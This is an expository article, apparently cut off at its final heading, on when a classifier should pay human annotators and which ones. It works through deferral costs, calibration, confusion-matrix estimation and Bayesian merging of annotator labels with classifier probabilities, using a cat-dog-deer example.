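# Choosing when a classifier should consult human annotators, and which ones

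## The decision, its costs and its parts

A classifier is a trained model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability for each class the input might belong to. Organisations that use classifiers often have people who can label the same inputs. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) mentions content moderation, where a model removes posts that plainly break the rules and people judge the ambiguous ones. It also mentions a search for supernovae that combined volunteers' votes with a neural network's output. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing people by cost, adds the example of a hospital that has to consult a doctor before acting on a model's diagnosis.

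Human annotators each give one label per input, usually for a fee, and sometimes make mistakes. More labels therefore do not always mean fewer errors, and even a helpful label can cost more than it saves. A system that uses annotators has to decide for every input whether to ask anyone, whom to ask, and what to do with a reply that contradicts the classifier.

### Three images and two annotators

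Suppose that every photograph shows a cat, a dog or a deer, and that a wrong final answer costs 1. The classifier's probabilities for three images are:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Image 2 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Image 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Two annotators are available, and each is equally reliable on all three classes:

| | Chance of the right answer | Chance of each wrong answer | Fee per label |
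|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Annotator B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The symbol m_j is the classifier's probability for class j, and the probabilities for each image sum to 1. Without human annotators, the final answer is the class with the highest probability, which is dog for all three images. Uncertainty is lowest for image 2, where there is hardly any, and highest for image 1, where deer is a close second.

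An annotator supplies much less than this, only a single label with no statement of confidence. Annotators could also be asked how confident they are, but *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) leaves this out on the grounds that people find it hard to judge their own confidence and that asking takes time.

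The value of a bare label depends on how the annotator tends to err. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, whose entry φ_lj gives the probability that the annotator answers l when the true class is j. Each column corresponds to one true class and sums to 1. A's matrix has 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.10 everywhere else; B's has 0.60 and 0.20. These are probabilities of an answer given the class, and are easily mistaken for probabilities of the class given the answer. A labels 80% of deer images "deer", but the probability that an image A labels "deer" really shows one also depends on how likely a deer was before A answered.

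Papers differ in how they lay out the table. Kerrigan and colleagues give each true class a column, as do Mallela and colleagues. Nalisnick and colleagues give each true class a row, so that the rows sum to 1, as do Paat and Shen (2025) in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*. Annotators A and B err evenly, so their numbers are the same in both layouts and wouldn't reveal a mix-up. A mix-up does change the numbers for an annotator who never mistakes a cat or a dog but calls 30% of deer dogs. With true classes in the columns, the row for the answer "dog" is 0, 1, 0.3 for cat, dog and deer, so a deer remains possible. If a programmer accidentally transposes the table, that row becomes 0, 1, 0, and deer is wrongly ruled out.

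### Calibration

The fee calculation works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% should be right. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Kerrigan and colleagues adjust their network's output before using it. In one of their test photographs, the human labeller mistook a bear for a dog. The network gave bear a probability of 0.86, which the adjustment lowered to 0.78.

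Large enough overconfidence can reverse the decision about whether to pay for a label. If the 0.95 on image 2 is accurate, the classifier is wrong on 5% of such images, so a label can reduce expected error by at most 0.05, which doesn't justify A's fee of 0.10. But if only 60% of the images scored 0.95 were really dogs, handing them to A would raise accuracy on them from 60% to 80%, a gain of 0.20 per image for a fee of 0.10.

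Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. With three equally common classes, a classifier that gave one third to each class on every image would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that this is because calibration is always relative to some grouping of the inputs. The usual check groups them by the classifier's highest probability. A model can be calibrated on the images scored 0.75 as a group and still be far off on the night-time photographs among them. In the running example, the classifier is calibrated, and its highest probability on an image is the chance that its answer is right.

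### Conditional independence

Most methods for merging answers also assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true class is known, one party's answer carries no further information about another's. Two parties can agree often without violating this assumption, simply because both are usually right. The assumption fails when they tend to make the same mistakes, as when a deer half hidden at dusk looks like a dog to both the annotator and the classifier. Their two votes for "dog" are then weaker evidence than two independent votes would be.

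In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out how much less a second opinion adds when it shares evidence with the first. They treat each party's evidence as a set of cues and define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If two answers are equally likely at the outset and the two parties are equally well informed, the correct procedure is to multiply each party's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives) by 1/(1 + λ) and add the results. Suppose each party alone favours dog over deer by 4 to 1. With no overlap, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the parties share half their cues, the odds are about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. If they share all their cues, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, because the second opinion only repeats the first. Someone who ignores the overlap would get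 94% in all three cases.

The independence assumption fails more badly on some images than on others. Kerrigan and colleagues measured the conditional mutual information between human and model labels, which is zero under exact independence. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with human labels, they found values between 0.03 and 0.04 for four networks. On ImageNet-16H, whose pictures carry artificial noise, the value was about 0.12 at the lowest noise level and above 0.3 at the highest. They call this dependence weak, and their test compares only the labels, not the model's probabilities. But the dependence grows as the pictures get harder, and a system is likely to buy human labels for hard pictures.

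A better classifier does not fix this and may make it worse. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a classifier that already extracts all the relevant information from an image. An annotator who sees only the same image can add nothing, but a formula that assumes independence will still change the probabilities and make them less accurate. Merging works better when the annotator has separate information. In a simulation with skin lesions, Nalisnick and colleagues gave the network only the picture and the simulated human only the patient's age, sex and lesion site. In that simulation, the best-calibrated network also gave the best merged prediction.

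The same worry applies between annotators. Paat and Shen, who assume that theirs are independent, concede that people's decisions can influence one another.

### Advising, deferring and combining

A person and a classifier can work together in three ways, and findings about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

In the most common arrangement, the classifier advises and the person decides, with mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 cases where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. In the same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and 0.23. The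 experiments differ so much that these averages are weak evidence about any particular application.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from how people weigh advice. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the workers using it. These results concern people who weigh evidence in their heads, so they don't count against using a formula to weigh it. They are a reason to collect an annotator's label before showing the classifier's answer, because a label given after seeing that answer is no longer independent of it.

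Deferring means handing an input to an annotator whose answer becomes final. The idea grew out of the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer at a lower cost than making a mistake. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces this option to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Later work, called learning to defer, passes the declined inputs to experts who differ in ability and price. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) write the loss of the whole system as the classifier's cost on the inputs it keeps plus the expert's cost on those it defers.

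If labels are free and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the annotator's chance of being right on an input exceeds the classifier's highest probability. Images 1 and 3 therefore go to A, whose 0.80 exceeds the classifier's 0.50 and 0.75, while the classifier labels image 2 itself. A's chance of being right is the same on every image in the example, but real annotators do better on some inputs than on others, so the system has to estimate their chance on each input. Nalisnick and colleagues show that in general it cannot do this perfectly when the annotator relies on information the system lacks.

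Deferring also discards the classifier's probabilities. If A calls image 1 a cat, the final answer is cat, whether the classifier gave cat 0.10 or 0.001. Combining keeps both the label and the probabilities, using Bayes' rule and the annotator's confusion matrix to merge them. A label can then be useful even if it would be wrong as the final answer. Suppose an annotator recognises deer but calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Deferring to this person would get every cat and dog wrong, but with the confusion matrix we can recover the true class each time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between requesting an answer and using it unchanged, but for numerical prediction. Its example is a weather model that consistently forecasts too high, whose forecasts become useful once somebody subtracts the bias.

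Research on combining human labels with classifier predictions has gradually come to address cost. Kerrigan and colleagues merged one annotator's label with a classifier's probabilities. *On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy* (Singh, Jain and Jha, 2023) extended the method to several annotators. Merging many labels naively can lead to poor accuracy, according to their project page, *Combining Human AI Predictions*, so their method keeps only some of them. Paat and Shen had the chosen annotators pick from a shortlist of classes, built from the classifier's output to contain the true class with a set probability. Both selection methods need an answer from every annotator before they can select any, so they save no money if each answer has to be paid for. PLACO, whose authors include Jain and Jha, instead predicts what each annotator would say and buys labels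 only from those it selects.

### The objective

Mistakes and fees must be in the same units before they can be weighed against each other. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives a standard form for the cost of deferring, in which passing an input to expert j costs α_j if the expert is wrong, plus a fee β_j whether or not the expert is right. In the running example, α_j is 1 for every expert, and β_j is 0.10 for A and 0.03 for B. If a mistake costs $20, A charges $2 and B charges 60 cents. Some applications have further charges. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes the price of extra information bought for the expert, who may not be able to use it.

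For a single input, whichever way the system reaches its final answer,

expected cost = probability that the final answer is wrong + expected fees.

The net score is expected accuracy minus expected fees, which equals 1 minus the expected cost. A label is worth requesting when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee, as Montreuil and colleagues state for their setting. Assigning a loss of 1 to every mistake is a simplification, since a clinic would want a missed tumour to count for more than a false alarm. Mozannar and Sontag's loss allows this.

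Fees change what deferring should do with the three images. The table gives totals over all three:

| Who gives the final answer | Expected correct answers | Fees | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all three | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| A on all three | 2.40 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| B on all three | 1.80 | 0.09 | 1.71 |
| A on images 1 and 3, classifier on image 2 | 2.55 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| A on image 1, classifier on images 2 and 3 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

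Sending every image to A scores worse than using the classifier alone, even though A is right 80% of the time and the classifier averages 73%. The rule for free labels, which sends images 1 and 3 to A, gets the most answers right, but on image 3 A's advantage is only 0.05 and the label costs 0.10. Sending A only image 1 brings the total to 2.40, the highest score of any division of the images among A, B and the classifier.

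## Estimating how each annotator errs

In the running example, the confusion matrices of annotators A and B are known. A real system has to estimate them, usually from few labels, because each label costs money and someone also has to establish the right answer.

### Counting against gold labels

The simplest method is to give the annotator images that already have gold labels, which are treated as true when annotators are scored. The column for cats then contains the share of images with the gold label "cat" that the annotator called "cat", the share they called "dog", and so on.

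Suppose that in a task with ten classes an annotator sees 20 cats and calls 17 of them "cat" and 3 "dog". The column then contains 0.85 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and zero for the other eight answers.

Zero counts cause errors when they are used as probabilities. An annotator who calls 2% of cats "deer" has a 67% chance of never doing so in 20 cats, so a zero count doesn't prove that the mistake can't happen. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for deer, and the annotator answers "deer", Bayes' rule multiplies the 0.98 by the estimated chance that this annotator calls a cat "deer". That estimate is zero, so the probability of cat becomes zero and stays there however many other annotators answer "cat".

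### Adding a prior

The usual remedy is to start the count with a stock of imaginary earlier answers, most of them correct. In mathematical terms the stock is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that sum to 1. It has one parameter for each possible answer, and the parameters behave like counts. After the real answers come in, the average estimate for an entry, called the posterior mean, is

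(prior parameter + number of times the annotator gave that answer) / (sum of the prior parameters + number of images).

A prior of 8.2 for the correct answer and 0.2 for each of the nine mistakes sums to 10, so it weighs as much as ten real answers:

| Answer when the image shows a cat | Count | Raw share | Prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 17 | 0.85 | 8.2 | 25.2 / 30 = 0.84 |
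| "Dog" | 3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 3.2 / 30 = 0.107 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 30 = 0.0067 |

The estimate for "cat" hardly changes, but no estimate is zero any more. If the same annotator recognises 84% of deer, the image above still has a 28% probability of being a cat. If a second annotator, who recognises 84% of cats and calls 2% of deer "cat", also labelled the image "cat", the probability would go back up to 94%.

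Both Kerrigan and colleagues and Mallela and colleagues use a prior of this shape for each column, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Kerrigan and colleagues choose the values so that the prior's most probable accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on its own training images. This requires no human labels, but it guesses people's accuracy from the classifier's, and networks usually do better on their training images than on new ones. In *BayesJudge*, a method for weighing conflicting human and AI judgments, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead justify a heavier diagonal on the grounds that annotators who have passed training or screening are generally right.

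The off-diagonal value needs care because it applies to so many cells. A prior with 8 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere contains 18 imaginary mistakes and only 8 imaginary correct answers, so it would lower the estimate for the 20 cats from 0.85 to 0.54. Very small values cause a problem when reporting the most probable matrix (the posterior mode), as Kerrigan and colleagues do, instead of the mean. Calculating the mode involves subtracting 1 from every parameter, so with a prior of 0.2, unseen mistakes are again given a probability of zero. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, avoids this by setting every parameter to 1 + 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

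### How many gold labels are enough

If an annotator's true accuracy on a class is p, an estimate from n gold images of that class has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 20 images, 2 with 100 and 1 with 500. An annotator measured at 95% on 20 cat images could easily have a true accuracy of 90%.

Errors of this size can change whether the system pays an annotator. In the running example, sending image 3 to A is worthwhile only if A's accuracy exceeds 0.85, which is the classifier's 0.75 plus the fee of 0.10. A's true accuracy is 0.80. If a builder tests A on 60 gold images and uses the fraction A gets right as the estimate, there is about a 13% chance that the estimate exceeds 0.85 and the system pays for labels worth less than the fee. The test costs 6 at A's fee of 0.10 per image. Deferring image 1 to A gains 0.20 after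 the fee, so 30 such images recover the cost of the test, not counting the cost of the gold labels.

Estimating a full matrix takes far more data than estimating a single accuracy figure. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 free entries per annotator, and with sixteen it has 240. *Split the Labor* (2026), which estimates the error rates of automated readers in a similar way, rejects a full matrix because it has too few labels, and pools the rare ones. Mallela and colleagues predicted annotators' answers less well on ImageNet-16H than on CIFAR-10H, which they attribute to more classes and fewer images for estimating each matrix. Since each column concerns only one true class, a builder can test annotators on equal numbers of images from common and rare classes without biasing the matrix. As *Split the Labor* also requires, the gold images used for estimation must not reappear in the final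 test of the system, or the results will look too good.

Kerrigan and colleagues measured how the error of their merged predictions fell as the number of labelled images grew. On CIFAR-10H, the merged predictions beat both the human labels and the network after very few images, and the researchers report that as few as ten are enough to estimate the parameters effectively. Calibration also improved early. For one network, ResNet-110, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 5.2 points before any adjustment. Ten labelled images reduced it to 3.0 for the network alone and 1.3 for the merged predictions. With 5,000 images the gaps were 3.0 and 1.8, so the extra data did not improve calibration further.

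Ten images in a ten-class task provide about one per column, so nearly all of that matrix comes from the prior. The shortcut works on CIFAR-10H because the workers there are right about 95% of the time, which is close to what a favourable prior assumes. It would fail with a weak annotator. Under the prior of 8.2 and 0.2, someone who is right 60% of the time would still be estimated at 80% accuracy on average after one image per class.

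These curves also describe the workers as a group, because the researchers drew one worker's label at random for each image and fitted a single matrix to those labels. In a separate test, they fitted a matrix to each worker, using 25 gold images per worker. Combining the workers' labels with ResNet-110's predictions gave an average error rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for the workers alone and 11.1% for the network alone. Results varied widely between workers, but even a rough individual matrix helped.

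The confusion-matrix method needs few labels largely because it uses the classifier's probabilities. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the network's predicted label, and estimated a confusion matrix for the network as well as for the human, combining ResNet-110 with the human labels was no more accurate than the human labels alone, even with 5,000 labelled images. Logistic regression, which learns all the weights from data, sometimes had a slightly lower error than the confusion-matrix method but needed many more labels.

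### Sharing data between annotators

When labels are scarce, a builder can estimate fewer numbers. The smallest useful matrix has one parameter, the annotator's overall accuracy a, with the remaining 1 − a spread evenly over the mistakes. Annotators A and B have matrices of this kind. For the annotator who calls 3 of 20 cats "dog", however, a one-parameter matrix would give that mistake a probability of 0.15/9, or about 0.017, when the observed rate is 0.15. Kerrigan and colleagues found that error falls quickly with the one-parameter matrix but then levels off higher than with the full one.

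Another option is to pool data across people. Complete pooling fits one matrix to everybody, which suits a crowd of similar workers but makes it impossible to choose between them. Partial pooling gives each annotator a separate matrix and pulls it towards the group's average, more strongly for those with few labels. A simple version uses the group's matrix as the prior. If the group calls 90% of cats "cat" and 8% "dog", a prior worth ten answers would give the annotator described above estimates of 0.87 for "cat" and 0.13 for "dog". Unlike a prior with equal off-diagonal values, this prior reflects that people mistake cats for dogs more often than for ships.

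In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested these choices on four collections of language data. In one, 164 workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, typically labelling 20 pairs each. Complete pooling recovered 89% of the gold labels, separate matrices 92% and partial pooling 93%. In another, where players of an online game labelled what phrases in a text referred to, separate matrices recovered 94% and partial pooling 89%. Paun and colleagues explain that a few good players had supplied most of the labels and many much weaker players the rest, so the average player resembled neither group. When such a split is visible, it is better to pool within each group.

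### Estimating without gold labels

Sometimes there are no gold labels at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates anyway. They were concerned with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. If we knew the true answers, we could count each doctor's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could infer the true answers. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, alternates between the two:

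1. Make a first guess at the probability of each class for each image, for instance from the share of votes.
2. Fill in every annotator's matrix by counting, with fractions of images. An image that is 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a dog counts as 0.7 of a cat and 0.3 of a dog. Estimate in the same way how common each class is.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with these matrices and class frequencies to get new probabilities for each image.
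4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, though different first guesses can lead to different final answers.

Kerrigan and colleagues adapt the method to a classifier. In step 3 they replace the general class frequencies with the classifier's probabilities for the particular image, and they adjust the classifier's calibration in the same loop. *BayesPath* makes a similar replacement, with a model's initial belief about each slide. The procedure can then run with a single annotator. Take the three images of the running example, start from A's matrix of 0.80 and 0.10, and suppose that A answers "deer", "dog" and "dog". Step 3 gives:

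| | A's answer | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | "Deer" | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Image 2 | "Dog" | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Image 3 | "Dog" | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Back in step 2, the dog column adds up to 2.09, with 1.95 of it from images that A called "dog", so A's estimated accuracy on dogs becomes 94%. The cat column adds up to less than 0.04, most of it from image 1, so A is estimated to call 71% of cats "deer". Three images are too few, and the example shows why this method also needs a prior.

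The adapted method also depends heavily on the classifier's calibration. If the classifier gives 0.95 to dog and 0.05 to deer on a picture of a deer, the method treats A's correct answer, "deer", mostly as a mistake on a picture of a dog. In Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments, EM needed more human labels than estimation with gold labels, but its merged predictions still beat both the human and the network.

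Without a classifier, the method generally needs at least three annotators. The reason is easiest to see with two equally common classes and annotators who are equally reliable on both. If annotator i is right with probability a_i and errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability c_ij = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j), which rearranges to

2c_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

One pair of annotators gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. Agreement of 80% could come from a perfect annotator and one who is right 80% of the time, or from two who are each right about 89% of the time. Adding a third annotator gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so annotator 1 is right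 90% of the time, and annotators 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

But 0.64 also has a negative square root. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, because the votes don't reveal which class is which. Paun and colleagues dealt with this by checking about five gold items per class. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that the method cannot tell correct answers from false ones if too many annotators deliberately answer wrongly, though they saw no sign of this in their data.

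A small set of gold labels is therefore valuable even when EM does most of the estimation. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled videos for testing audio-visual models, keeps the classes of its gold items fixed throughout and starts each annotator's matrix from their errors on those items. It also gives its in-house experts a prior of 50 counts on the diagonal. This is a strong assumption, because adding 50 imaginary correct answers to a record of 17 out of 20 would raise the estimated accuracy from 85% to 96%. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) has only two labellers, both language models, and uses 400 human gold labels to set the starting values. Two labellers are too few for votes alone to determine their matrices, so its estimates depend on those starting values and on the prior.

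### When annotators share errors

The algebra above assumes conditional independence, and its estimates are badly wrong without it. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time, but the first two always give the same answer, right or wrong. They agree with each other on every image and with the third on 68% of images. The formula then estimates that the first two are always right and that the third is right 68% of the time. The only annotator with independent information gets the lowest estimate, and a system that used these estimates would pay the first two for identical labels.

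*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar failure among AI models judging whether statements are true. Dawid and Skene's method can count agreement on a false statement as evidence that the models are right. It then underestimates their error rates so much that pairs of models can agree on falsehoods more often than those estimates allow. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which human annotators also tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

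Some newer methods try to correct for dependence between labellers' errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reduces the weight of labellers whose errors are correlated, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for each pair of labellers, so that agreement between two similar ones counts for less. Both address language models, which often share training data or a base model. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume independence only among items with the same observable features, such as the length or complexity of a text, so their method allows for shared errors that come from those features but not from anything unrecorded. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), error rates can only be narrowed to a range without any independence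 assumption.

Gold labels don't require that assumption. In the example with the two identical annotators, 50 gold images would expose the mistake, because an annotator who is right 80% of the time would mislabel about ten of them and a perfect annotator would mislabel none. When annotators see the same difficult images, collecting a modest gold set usually helps more than building a more elaborate model of their votes.

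### Easy and hard images of one class

A confusion matrix uses the same error rates for every image of a class, but some images are harder to label than others. On ImageNet-16H, Kerrigan and colleagues' human labels were wrong 10% of the time at the lowest level of image noise and 40% at the highest, with the same sixteen classes. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from CIFAR-10H, including a black cat's face that people often take for the horns of a deer and a landscape with the gold label "deer" that confuses nearly everyone.

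The matrix can therefore overstate the value of a label on a hard image. Suppose A's 80% is an average of 98% on clear pictures and 62% on dim ones, and image 1 is dim. Deferring it to A then gains 0.12 in accuracy for a fee of 0.10, a net gain of 0.02 instead of the 0.20 calculated from the matrix. The same kind of overestimate occurs if the gold images are easier than the ones the system will send to annotators.

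One alternative, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability α and each image an easiness β. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). An annotator with an ability of 2 would be right 98% of the time on an image with an easiness of 2, and 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. But GLAD doesn't model which classes an annotator confuses. Lefort and colleagues note that it also infers an image's difficulty from the annotators' answers alone. It therefore can't help a system decide whether to request the first label for an image.

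*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds several item-level effects to the older model, including one for guessing. Such additions don't always improve the final labels. On the sentence pairs, Paun and colleagues got 93% both from a model with annotator and item effects and from partial pooling without item effects. For a system that must choose before seeing any answers, it is simpler to fit separate matrices to groups of items it can recognise in advance, such as day and night photographs, though two groups need twice as many gold labels for the same precision.

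### Checking for changes over time

All of the matrices so far assume that an annotator's habits stay the same. Zhang and colleagues list fatigue among the reasons labels conflict, but their method also gives each annotator one fixed matrix, estimated from running counts. These counts are slow to reflect a change. If an annotator gets 95% of the first 400 labels right and then 70% of the next 40, their overall accuracy is still 93%.

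Mixing gold images into the ordinary work reveals such a change sooner, provided the annotator can't recognise them. For an annotator who normally gets 95% right, an alarm set at four or more mistakes in a batch of 20 gold images goes off falsely in 1.6% of batches. It goes off in 59% of batches if accuracy falls to 80%, and in 89% if accuracy falls to 70%. With 100 annotators, there will be one or two false alarms per round, so it is better to respond to an alarm with a second batch than to dismiss the annotator. Once a change is confirmed, the matrix should be re-estimated from recent answers. Some systems also update their trust in annotators while they work on an image.

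An annotator's pattern of mistakes can suggest their cause. A tired annotator should make more errors late in a session and fewer after a break. If an annotator's idea of a class has drifted, one confusion becomes more common while the rest of the confusion matrix stays about the same, and clearer instructions may correct the drift. Careless answering makes the matrix's columns look alike, because the answers no longer depend on the image.

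Overall accuracy is a poor test for carelessness. Paun and colleagues examined a player in the online game who gave the same answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the true class. That answer is correct for more than 60% of the items in a typical collection of this kind, so a player can look reasonably accurate without reading anything. A gold check with equal numbers of items from every class quickly reveals such players, who score about 25% when there are four classes. If the matrix is accurate, Bayes' rule gives their answers almost no weight, so they do little harm to the final labels, but the system still pays for each one.

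## Combining annotators' labels with the classifier's probabilities

Once the system has an annotator's label and confusion matrix, Bayes' theorem determines how far the label should move the classifier's probabilities. For a label l and a classifier output m, the theorem gives

P(class j | l, m) ∝ P(class j | m) × P(answer l | class j, m).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system computes the right-hand side for every class and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the classifier is calibrated, the first factor is m_j. The second factor would require a separate confusion matrix for every output the classifier can produce, so Kerrigan and colleagues assume conditional independence. Under that assumption, the second factor is φ_lj, and the score of class j is m_j × φ_lj.

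With several annotators whose errors are also independent of one another, each label contributes one more factor:

score of class j = m_j × φ_lj for the first label × φ_lj for the second label × …,

where each φ comes from the matrix of the annotator who gave that label. Suppose that A calls image 1 "deer" and B calls it "dog":

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
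| Chance that A answers "deer" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance that B answers "dog" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score (the product) | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.064 |
| Score divided by the total, 0.096 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Deer has the highest probability, at 67%. A majority vote would have chosen dog, which is both B's answer and the classifier's top choice. Deer comes out ahead because A's label is stronger evidence than B's. A's "deer" multiplies the odds of deer against dog by 0.80/0.10 = 8, while B's "dog" divides them by only 3, and the classifier gave dog only a slightly higher probability than deer. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that weighting the votes doesn't help when the only voters are one person and one classifier, because the vote with more weight always wins and the result can never be more accurate than the better of the two.

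The order of the labels doesn't matter, and only annotators who were consulted contribute a factor. Multiplying by the overall frequency of each class would count it twice, because a calibrated classifier's probabilities already reflect it.

### Correcting an overconfident classifier

The rule multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the annotators' evidence, so an overconfident classifier gets too much weight. On image 3, the classifier gives 0.75 to dog, 0.20 to deer and 0.05 to cat. If A answers "deer", deer becomes the most probable class, at 67%. If an overconfident classifier had instead given 0.930, 0.066 and 0.004, dog would still be the most probable class after A's answer, at 64%, even though A's label should have decided the result.

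The usual correction is temperature scaling, which replaces each probability m_j by

m_j^(1/T) / (sum over all classes k of m_k^(1/T)).

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, the formula takes square roots and rescales them, which turns 0.930, 0.066 and 0.004 back into 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Kerrigan and colleagues choose T by combining how probable it makes the gold labels with a prior centred on about 1.65, because networks are usually overconfident. Since T is the only number to estimate, the method needs only a few gold images.

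Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so it leaves the classifier's own accuracy unchanged, but it does change the merged answers. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by applying a range of temperatures to one network, which gave the same labels with different confidence each time, and merging each version with the same human labels. The merged error approached the network's own error when they made the network very overconfident, and the human's error when they made it very underconfident. Their fitted temperature lay between these extremes and gave a lower error than either.

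### Gains in accuracy

Kerrigan and colleagues established this way of merging. Using one worker's label per image, they fitted the confusion matrix and the temperature on up to 70% of the images and tested the merged predictions on the remaining 30%. On CIFAR-10H, the error rates were 6.10% for the network ResNet-164, 4.62% for the human labels and 2.85% for the combination. On the least noisy ImageNet-16H images, they were 11.1% for the network VGG-19, 9.99% for the human labels and 6.62% for the combination. In both cases the combination was much more accurate than the human labels, even though the classifier alone was less accurate than they were.

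The paper's appendix gives slightly lower errors for the same two pairings, 2.78% and 6.03%, along with results for other networks and other ways of merging. The table shows some of them, as percentages of images labelled wrongly:

| | Human | Network | Merged, network's labels only | Merged, uncorrected probabilities | Merged, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
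| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet-BC | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, lowest noise | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, highest noise | 39.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

On CIFAR-10H, nearly all of the gain comes from the network's probabilities. They identify the images the network classifies with low confidence, where a human label should count most.

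However, poorly calibrated probabilities can be less useful than the classifier's labels alone. On the least noisy ImageNet-16H images, merging human labels with VGG-19's uncorrected probabilities produced more errors than merging them with its labels. After temperature scaling, merging with the probabilities produced fewer errors. At the highest noise level, temperature scaling made no real difference, and the human labels removed only about a tenth of the network's errors.

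All of these results come from photographs, and Kerrigan and colleagues caution that other tasks may turn out differently. The experiments also used a human label on every image, which anyone paying for labels would try to avoid.

### Copied labels and repeated evidence

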